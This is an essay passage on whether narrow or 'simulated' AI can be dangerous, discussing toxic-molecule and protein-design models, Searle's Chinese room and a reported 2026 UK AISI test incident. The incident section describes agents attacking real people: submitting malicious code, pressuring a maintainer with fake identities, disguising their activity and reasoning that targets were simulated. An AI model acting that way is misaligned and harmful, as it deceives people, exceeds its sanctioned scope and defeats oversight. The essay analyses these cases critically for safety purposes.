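Critics doubt that the comparison with earlier technologies will last. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with what came before. Narayanan (2026) himself, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers the framework correct unless the trend breaks, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. The Hugging Face break-in exposes another weak point, because those agents used access nobody had meant to give them.

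These objections are much weaker for a narrow system, because a limit on access is easier to maintain when the system cannot look for a way around it. Narrowness therefore adds some safety, provided that people actually set limits and the actions they permit are not themselves dangerous.

### Specialised models in chemistry and biology

Drug design is a good test because the permitted actions can be dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues mention a case that Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in 2022 in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Urbina's company used a model to propose molecules that might work as medicines without poisoning the patient. For a conference on how new technology affects chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that met the threshold they had set,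 including some known chemical warfare agents. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted, and they did not look into how anyone could make them.

The system was narrow in purpose, training data and competence. Its narrowness did not make it harmless, because the ability to tell toxic molecules from safe ones can be used to find toxic molecules as well as to avoid them. Removing that ability would make the model safer but worse at designing medicines.

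Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough for disaster. A hostile expert who wanted a new biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological capabilities, and a model that seems far from intelligent could still organise knowledge in a dangerous way. The article accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, which fits the argument of Bengio and colleagues. Some of its other examples are less apt. It mentions GPT-4o's flattery and its possible role in several suicides, but GPT-4o was a general-purpose model with one harmful tendency, not a narrow system.

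In biology, the most advanced specialised tools design proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. These tools have become much better at this one job without becoming any more general. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, notes that early projects had to test between ten thousand and a hundred thousand designs to find some that worked, while recent methods find them among tens or hundreds. A useful medicine, or a harmful agent, would have to do more than attach to its target.

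### Materials, skill and a willing person

The obvious reply is that a molecule designed on a computer can poison people only if someone obtains the materials, has the skill to make it and wants to use it. The RAND researchers made a similar point about extinction. Urbina and colleagues' results are consistent with this reply, since their software removed one of several obstacles.

The reply is more reassuring about some users than others. A novice with a list of toxic molecules is still a long way from a weapon, but a trained chemist with a laboratory may already have everything except the design. If anyone can download a tool, its conditions of use include people like that chemist, and whether it is harmless depends on what they could do with it. The reply is also less reassuring about attacks on computer networks, which need no special materials. WannaCry, for example, spread without anyone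 having to manufacture anything.

Several results from 2026 help show how long the need for skill will remain an obstacle. Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, gave two general-purpose Claude models long instructions on how to run a protein-design project. The models then chose and operated specialised design tools without human input into any design decision. Outside laboratories made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets. The models produced working designs for 14 of the 15 targets with usable measurements, and 354 of the 1,320 designs attached. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that any laboratory could run such a project, because all the design tools were open-source.

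OpenAI reports that its work with Ginkgo cut the cost of producing protein by 40 per cent, in a laboratory where machines did the hands-on work. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with the filters that normally block hazardous requests switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model scored higher than any earlier model on three of four tests of knowledge. It also excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein-design work. A company may therefore gain little by keeping a specialised tool private if a general model can rebuild something similar from the published description.

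None of these studies measured whether a novice with such help could make a weapon. Anthropic's instructions contained a lot of expert knowledge, professional laboratories did the physical work, and an attacker would need access to a laboratory like Ginkgo's. The studies weaken the reply about skill but do not refute it. They have little bearing on materials, which governments and suppliers can still control.

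Narrowness makes no difference when a person is willing to use the system for harm. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. It still argues that governments and criminals can do great harm with these systems, even if the software has neither autonomy nor self-awareness.

### How narrow systems become parts of broader ones

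Shanehsazzadeh's experiment also shows how narrow tools can become part of a broader system without being changed. Each specialised tool did the same limited job as before. One generated shapes, another found suitable sequences, and another predicted whether a design would attach to its target. The Claude models researched the target, decided which part of it to aim at, picked the tools and ran further rounds of improvement when these seemed likely to help. The combined system could do nearly all of the design work, so an assessor who examined its parts separately would have been right to call each tool narrow but would have underestimated the system.

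Something similar can happen to a system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask their proposed Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and have other software carry out the answers. The combined system would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself is designed to have no goals.

Narrowness also loses its value as a safeguard when general models learn to do specialised work. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented evidence that this has begun in biology. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate the shapes of small proteins that might attach to them. The laboratory company Onava tested 322 candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35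 of them (10.9 per cent) attached. Of those 35, 18 attached to a single target and only one to the hardest.

GPT-6.2 did only part of the work in that experiment. One specialised model proposed the sequence of amino acids (the chemical units from which a cell builds a protein), and others helped to choose the candidates. A separate experiment tested whether GPT-6.2 could produce sequences itself. For small proteins that researchers already knew, the results ranged from 75 successes in 88 attempts on one target to 8 in 59 on another. For three new shapes, 14 of 107 proteins attached.

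Specialised models retain some advantages. The original study of RFdiffusion, a leading protein-design model, reported higher laboratory success rates than GPT-6.2 achieved, although these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and what they count as binding to a target. But on a set of 30 computer-based design problems, 43.7 per cent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. OpenAI's models are still clearly weak at predicting the complete structure of a protein. In UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in Nature, OpenAI's head of life-science research calls the work a proof of feasibility and stresses that key stages still need specialised systems.

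Some scientists quoted there suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data and have not learned the general patterns of protein biology. As evidence against this, OpenAI reports that, for a single new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of attachment. This makes it less likely that the model simply recalled an answer, but it does not show how much biology the model has learned. That question has limited bearing on harm, because a protein that attaches to its target will do so whether its design came from memory or from general principles.

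Anthropic's general models have reached this level too, not just OpenAI's. UA.News also describes a test by Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, in which Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did.

These results make the distinction between narrow and general systems less useful for locating dangerous capabilities. A regulator could once have listed the specialised biological models and monitored them. Now a user of a general model can switch from one protein task to another, or to a task that doesn't involve proteins, by changing the written instructions, and the developer does not need to retrain the model. Companies and governments can still limit who uses a model. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-Rosalind only to eligible organisations. Such restrictions can reduce harm, but they do not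 change what the model can do.

### What narrowness protects against

Narrowness offers the most protection against a system that escapes control in pursuit of the wrong outcome. A trading program that is losing money will not hide its losses from its operators or move to another computer to avoid a shutdown, because it cannot represent operators or shutdowns. This protection lasts as long as the program stays narrow and nobody makes it part of something broader. Even then, the program can produce a wrong outcome within its own domain. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, could ruin its owner even though it dealt only with bottles.

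Narrowness can make accidents either less or more likely. A narrow system is easier to test because its job includes fewer kinds of situation, but it may also miss a danger that any person would recognise, as the Roomba would if it had the body of a lorry. Which effect is larger depends on how much events outside the task can interfere with it. Nothing from outside appears on a chessboard, so thorough testing can cover what matters. On roads and in financial markets, unforeseen events are common, and a system competent only at its own task cannot detect when one of them has made its usual response dangerous.

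Narrowness limits the variety of harm that misuse can cause more than the severity. A general assistant might help with fraud, hacking and poisoning, while a model that predicts toxicity is useful to a criminal only for poisoning. If the one thing a narrow system does well is dangerous, protection has to come from controls on who can use it, controls on materials, or defences against the attack itself.

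## Simulation: whether a system without real beliefs or desires can be dangerous

Many AI agents in use today are not narrow, so anyone who calls them harmless needs a different reason. A common one is that AI only simulates thought. People use the word "simulated" for at least three things, and these differ in what they imply about safety:

- *A simulated mind.* The system behaves like a thinking being but has no beliefs, desires or experiences.
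- *A simulated character.* A language model writes the lines of somebody, such as a helpful assistant or a villain, much as an actor speaks the lines of a part.
- *A simulated environment.* The system acts on an imitation, such as a mock computer network, and nothing outside the imitation changes.

An unreal environment limits harm directly, much as a chess program's confinement to the board does. A pilot who crashes in a flight simulator hurts nobody, because the aircraft is not real. An autopilot presumably has no mind, but its failure can still cause a real crash, so it takes a further argument to show that a system without a real mind is not dangerous. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known attempt at such an argument.

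### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take the answers for those of a native speaker, but the man has no idea what the questions or the answers mean. Searle argued as follows:

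1. The man produces the right answers by following a program, and he does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks, since it too handles symbols only by their form.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The most common objection is that the man is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Critics answer that he would then contain a second system that understands Chinese although he does not. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than 45 years.

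Another objection, which bears more on safety, is that the symbols might acquire meaning if the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered by imagining his man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, so he understands no more than before.

That may be a good defence of Searle's view of understanding, but it also describes a robot that acts in the world with nobody inside who knows what it is doing. If the rules prescribed symbols that made the robot swing its arm at a bystander, the blow would do just as much harm whether or not the man knew what the symbols did. The thought experiment also sets no limit on what a program can do, since it only makes Searle's point if the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

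### Searle against Bostrom

Searle drew a conclusion about safety much later. In October 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes the central claim, which is that such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The argument has three premises:

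1. Computers have no consciousness.
2. Without consciousness, a machine has no real motivation, and so no real malice.
3. Without real motivation, machines are in no danger of turning on people by themselves.

Searle did not think AI was harmless in every way. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises the review as saying that people can misuse computers just as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Searle denied only the wrong-outcome route to harm, in which a machine brings about a disaster of its own accord.

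Searle based the premise about consciousness on his Chinese room argument, so anyone who thinks the whole system understands Chinese will probably reject it. The link between consciousness and motivation is also disputable, since people seem to have desires they are unaware of. But Searle held elsewhere that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could become conscious. The replies that matter most for safety don't depend on these questions, because they are objections to the claim that a system without motivation can't be dangerous.

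Bostrom had anticipated the problem. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, reports that his definition of superintelligence takes no position on consciousness. In a footnote, he also declined to assume that such a machine would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. Unlike Searle, he believed it could have such thoughts, but he called the question irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI adds that Searle's review mentions neither passage.

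In a reply to Rodney Brooks and others, quoted by MIRI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why it might not matter whether a system has real beliefs or desires. He located the danger in "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where people specify an objective and a decision is good if it scores well on that objective. If the objective includes only some of the variables that affect the outcome, the system will choose whatever values give the highest score, often pushing the omitted variables to extremes. For example, if a delivery system's objective counts only parcels per hour, the best-scoring solution may have its vans driving as fast as they can, because the risk to pedestrians doesn't affect the score. This could happen even if the system had no ill will towards pedestrians.

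Russell also argued that any sufficiently capable system would protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. This argument is more speculative than the one about omitted variables, and it does not apply to systems too narrow to represent their own shutdown. The omitted-variables argument holds for quite simple systems, including Wiener's bottle factory.

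In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts Searle's Chinese room argument for the sake of argument, then reasons from Searle's own concession that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström imagines such a duplicate of an ordinary person. On Searle's view it has no desires, but some structure in it must play the part that desires play in the person, or its behaviour would differ. Häggström calls such structures "z-desires" (z for "zombie"). A person can come to want to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate can acquire a z-desire to do so, and it will then behave just as the person would.

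Häggström offers the example of a chess program for readers who find duplicated brains too fanciful. Like Samuel's checkers player, the program adjusts how it scores positions by playing against itself, and it may come to give a high score to positions with both rooks on the same file. It then tends to move its rooks onto the same file, though no programmer asked for that. Searle can call this a z-desire that leads to a z-choice, but Häggström argues that the prefix is "utterly inconsequential" for the opponent.

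These replies refute the claim that a machine without real motivation cannot turn on people, but they do not show that one is likely to. A chess program's preference about rooks affects only the game, and the program is far less capable than Bostrom's machine that wipes out humanity to make paper clips. Häggström's comparison shows that a lack of real desires would not stop such a machine. Whether anything else would stop it depends on capabilities, access and goals.

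A defender of Searle could argue that only a conscious being can plan well enough to be dangerous. MIRI admits that nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows which mental abilities depend on consciousness. But Searle cannot make this argument himself, because he granted that unconscious machines could fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess, and even that a program might match everything a human brain does outwardly.

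His premise probably seems convincing because "turning on people" has two meanings. It can mean acting out of hatred or resentment, which a machine without motives cannot do by definition. It can also mean taking a series of actions that harm people although nobody asked for the harm, and the machine's lack of motives doesn't rule that out. People who fear AI mostly worry about the second.

### Goals without wanting

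A system without desires can still have a functional goal, which is an outcome that its behaviour steers towards. Observers can test for one by putting an obstacle in the way and checking whether the system changes its behaviour to reach the same outcome by other means. A strong chess program passes this test easily. If its opponent stops an attack on one side of the board, it finds moves that win on the other.

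MIRI correctly cites Knight Capital's faulty trading program as a case of great harm without malice, but the program had no functional goal of losing money. If the exchanges had rejected its orders, it would not have switched to another way of losing money, so the loss was an accident. When a system does have a functional goal, blocking one route to the harm may not be enough, because the system may take another.

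The test can seem too easy to pass, since a river also gets round a boulder and reaches the sea. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested telling the cases apart by asking whether describing a system in terms of goals helps to predict its behaviour. We can already predict where a river will go from gravity and the shape of the land. A chess program's next move is very hard to predict from its circuits, but if we assume that it aims to win, we can predict that it probably will.

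Searle might object that the word "goal" already implies a mind. MIRI answers that Bostrom's argument does not need the word, because one can say instead that the system reliably selects actions that lead to a particular outcome. Where the goal came from is a separate question. Samuel traced any apparent intention in a machine to its programmer, which explains the chess program's aim of winning but explains its tendency to double its rooks much less well.

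### Storms, sums and chess moves

In 1980, Searle answered people who expect a simulated mind to be a real one by saying that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave everyone drenched, or that a simulated fire will burn the neighbourhood down. Applied to safety, the comparison suggests that a simulated plan to hurt people would hurt nobody.

Arithmetic does not fit this pattern. A computer that simulates a clerk adding a column of figures produces a sum as correct and useful as the clerk's. A program that simulates a chess player likewise produces legal moves that win games.

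Searle resisted even these examples. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* reports that he argued in his review that a computer's output of 4 for 2 + 2 means nothing until a person interprets it. He also denied that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue literally played chess when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was not conscious of playing. Even if Searle is right on both points, Kasparov lost the match. A bank's computer likewise changes what its customers can spend, and a customer whose account is empty is no better off if the computer did not really subtract.

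Whether a simulation has real effects depends on two things. The first is whether the effect requires a particular material or only a particular output. Getting wet requires water, which a weather program does not contain, while a sum requires only the right numeral, which a computer can produce as well as a clerk can. The second is what the output is connected to. If a program that simulates storms over a valley also controls the gates of a dam, its simulated rain will never wet anybody, but if it wrongly predicts a flood and opens the gates, the released water will flood people downstream.

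If experience depends on the biology of the brain, as Searle believed, a program that imitates a brain has no more experience than a weather program has rain. But a program can still produce a real plan, just as it can produce a real sum, because whether a plan's steps would work doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. The danger of an AI agent comes mainly from the actions it selects and the equipment or accounts that carry them out, so it could be just as dangerous even if Searle is right about its mind.

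### Playing a character

A language model can also simulate in the way an actor does, as Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A model trained to continue text has learned to continue dialogue by many kinds of characters. To make a chatbot, developers put the user's words into a script in which the other speaker is a helpful assistant, and the model supplies that speaker's next lines. On this account, a chatbot says "I want" because the words suit the character it is playing.

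The comparison with acting is imperfect, because an actor plays one part at a time. At any point in a conversation, many characters could have produced the text so far, and Shanahan and colleagues propose that the model keeps all of them available until further text narrows the choice. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may output that it has thought of an object, but it has not chosen one unless it has written the choice down somewhere. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

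Shanahan and colleagues cautioned that a model can be dangerous even if it is only playing a role. Fiction contains many machines that resist being switched off, and a model may continue a conversation in the same way. Software that runs an agent's commands will run them whether or not they are part of a role. If the model can also send emails or move money, they warned, someone may lose real savings to a fictional character.

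The defence that a system was "only role-playing" therefore cannot show that the system did no harm. Whether it was role-playing may still affect what to expect next, whom to blame and how to respond.

If a goal belongs to a character the model is playing, it should come and go with the context. The model should not pursue the same aim through thousands of unrelated conversations, as a person with a grudge might, but small changes in context should have large effects on its behaviour. The weakness of this account is that almost any behaviour fits some character, so naming the character afterwards explains very little. The account becomes testable when someone specifies in advance which change of context should stop the behaviour.

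Whether a model is simulating affects blame less than it may first seem. Audiences do not blame an actor for a character's murders, because nobody has died, but they would blame one who knowingly fired a loaded gun. A model's commands can likewise cause real harm when they take effect. The people who can answer for that harm are those who trained the model, gave it tools and decided how closely to supervise it, whether it was playing a part or pursuing a goal of its own.

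If role-play explains a model's harmful behaviour, developers can address it by rewording the instructions that bring on the harmful character, or by training the model further so that it keeps to the assistant's role under pressure. Limits on access work under either explanation, so someone who cannot tell which one is right can begin with those.

### An attack on real people during a test

An incident in July 2026 involved all three senses of "simulated". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. But the testers had deliberately left the agents connected to the real internet and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

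According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

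Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and the behaviour shows signs of a functional goal, since the agent kept trying new routes to the data when earlier ones failed. The testers had made this more likely, because faulty instructions in a number of runs made it seem that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The test setup cannot fully explain the behaviour, though, because in some runs the agent did the same thing when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

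In its written reasoning, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it had mistaken a real person for a character in a game, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task works from a running summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary from just before the attack, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

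The added statements changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. Once about four had been added, the model mostly answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When a section explicitly forbade the attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they answered that it would harm someone. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, and slight at most in the rest.

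The researchers listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid inference that models made about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers who use such tools keep the same kind of file. Every invalid inference the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they accept that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

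These findings count against the idea that Mythos 5 was merely playing a hacker in a game, at least if learning that the game was real should have ended the performance. The role-play account could still hold if the character did not care that the game was real, but it would then predict the same behaviour as a reckless functional goal. The outright ban did change the outcome in most replays, so instructions could still affect the behaviour.

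Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how widespread the behaviour was. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, identified the main justification in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main grounds for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
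| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the score is less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which might carry out an attack if it became easier. The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better than it did. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of this is real improvement, because those models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than its predecessors. This result is hard to interpret, because in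 89 per cent of runs the model's reasoning stated, correctly, that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as UK AISI's analysis, reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026), when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Anthropic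 also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures are not necessarily confined to cybersecurity.

### Malice, responsibility and belief

This incident fits Searle's view of malice well. Nothing in the published analyses suggests that Mythos 5 bore the maintainer any ill will. The maintainer was a way to get at the data. Anthropic (2026) likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in a separate assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. People who picture AI risk as a machine that comes to hate its makers can learn from Searle, but he was wrong to treat hatred as necessary for the danger. Fake identities put pressure on a real person without it.

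He was also right to look for responsibility among people. UK AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that this incident and similar ones at other organisations shared the same failure, a lack of monitoring. The people responsible for the agent did not know what it was doing until their security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

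Searle's distinction between producing a sentence and believing it is useful for investigators. In July, Anthropic said that in three of its incidents Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its main evidence was repeated statements to that effect in the models' reasoning. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation and now thinks it should not have based such strong claims about belief on the models' own statements.

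Several findings changed its assessment of Mythos 5. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual results from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. At several points the original model had noted in its reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Given moderately strong evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

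Another of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7, behaved differently. Its reasoning correctly identified the target as a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. This difference between the two models matters for preventing a repeat, and researchers could establish it without deciding whether either model believed anything.

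Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. According to figures they cite, 0.76 per cent of the traffic in OpenAI's internal use of its models showed signs that the model mistook real work for a simulation.

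## Understanding: four things the word can mean

Whether Pinker was right that an AI system either understands the world or is too inept to cause a catastrophe depends on what "understands" means. Take a mechanic who understands engines. She has the experience of seeing how an engine works, and she can explain to an apprentice why this one overheated. She has a mental picture of how the radiator, the coolant and the thermostat affect one another, and she can repair a model she has never seen before. In people these things mostly go together, so one word covers them all. In machines they can come apart, and people who disagree about whether AI understands often have different ones in mind:

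- *Conscious grasp* is the experience of seeing what something means or why it is so.
- *Explanation* is the ability to give reasons that other people can follow.
- A *world model* is an internal representation of how a domain works, usable for more than one task in it.
- *Robust competence* is success that survives novelty, including cases different in kind from the familiar ones.

If understanding means robust competence, it is contradictory to claim that capability can generalise to new kinds of cases without understanding, because a system would have to succeed in those cases without being able to. Some philosophers use the word in roughly this way. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses Robert Brandom, who holds that understanding mathematics is a matter of mastering its moves and that there is no need to wait for an inner light to go on.

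If understanding means conscious grasp, the claim may well be true. Searle's Chinese room was meant to show that a system can have the capability without the understanding. The mathematician Roger Penrose is less willing to separate the two. According to *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, he thinks no computation can produce understanding. Arguments of this kind rely on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unprovable. They claim that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, while a machine bound by the rules cannot prove it. The usual reply is that the mathematicians know only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. Even a successful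 version of the argument would give little reassurance about safety, since a machine could break into a computer network without being able to prove the statements in question.

If understanding means being able to explain, capability can generalise without it. A chess grandmaster can judge a new position well without being able to say what the judgement rests on. The reverse also happens, when a student can recite an explanation but not apply it.

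Whether capability can generalise without understanding is an empirical question only if "understanding" means having a world model. Some competence clearly doesn't need such a model. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Achilles, who succeeded in battle largely through strength, speed and reflexes, which would also have served him against opponents he had never met. It is much harder to say how far a system can get without a model in a domain as varied as conversation or computer security.

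### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is closely associated with the idea of "competence without comprehension". The title of his 2009 paper, *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, comes from a Victorian critic who was appalled by the idea that a process could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought that the critic had described Darwin's theory accurately and that the theory was right.

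A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. This leaves more food for the chick, but the chick does not need to know that this is the reason. The larva of the caddis fly has a food sieve that closely resembles a lobster trap. People who make lobster traps can say why each part is there, but Dennett argued that the reasons for the sieve's design are not represented anywhere, either in the larva or in the process of natural selection that preserved the designs that worked.

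Dennett saw a similar inversion in Turing's work. Before electronic computers, hundreds of people did scientific calculations for a living, and many had degrees in mathematics. They knew what arithmetic was, but Turing showed that the job did not require that knowledge. A machine that only follows rules about symbols can do arithmetic perfectly, and with suitable instructions it can carry out any other computation.

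The objection that a programmer supplied the comprehension a computer lacks, and natural selection the comprehension a cuckoo chick lacks, is only partly right. Samuel similarly traced a machine's apparent intentions to its author. The objection is correct for a pocket calculator, whose designers understood arithmetic, but not for the cuckoo, because natural selection understands nothing and supplied only a very long process of trial and error.

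Learned systems fall between the two. Samuel understood his training procedure but did not know which weights it would produce. Language models are a special case, because people who understood their subjects wrote much of the training text. Dennett pointed out that people can use language to pass information to one another without understanding what they are repeating, and a language model could do the same.

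A related dispute concerns Searle's view that a computer's output, unlike a human thought, has meaning only because people interpret it. Dennett replied, in a passage that Nanay (2006) quotes, that human thoughts also have derived meaning, as products of natural selection. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett's reasoning does not establish this for thoughts. The dispute has little bearing on capability, because a competence can work just as well if it came from elsewhere.

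The origin of a competence does affect how widely it works. Natural selection fitted the cuckoo chick's routine to the nests its ancestors hatched in. If food became so plentiful that pushing out eggs brought no benefit, the chick would presumably push them out anyway. The cuckoo therefore shows that an animal can succeed in a new nest without conscious grasp, explanation or much of a world model, but not that it can succeed in circumstances of a different kind.

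Dennett also did not believe that competence could grow indefinitely without any comprehension. He thought that the more a device could do, the less persuasive it became to insist that it comprehended nothing. In his view, comprehension comes in degrees and is made of parts that do not comprehend, much as a living cell is made of parts that are not alive. His view therefore gives little support to the claim that a highly capable AI has no understanding.

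### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described in 1981 a machine that would converse sensibly about anything for an hour without any intelligence of its own. It works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour.
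2. The user types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and returns its second sentence, B.
3. The user types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and returns its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He inferred that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He accepted that a machine with general means of learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, rather than merely display its makers'.

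McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes Block's verdict. He points out that nobody would need to write the answers by hand. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into an equivalent table. He argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. A similarly titled reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not its internal processing.

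Block needed the machine to be only logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. For real systems, its size is decisive. Suppose that a conversation is only 100 words long and that each word is one of 10,000. The number of possible sequences is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if every atom stored one entry, the table would have room for only one in every 10³²⁰ sequences.

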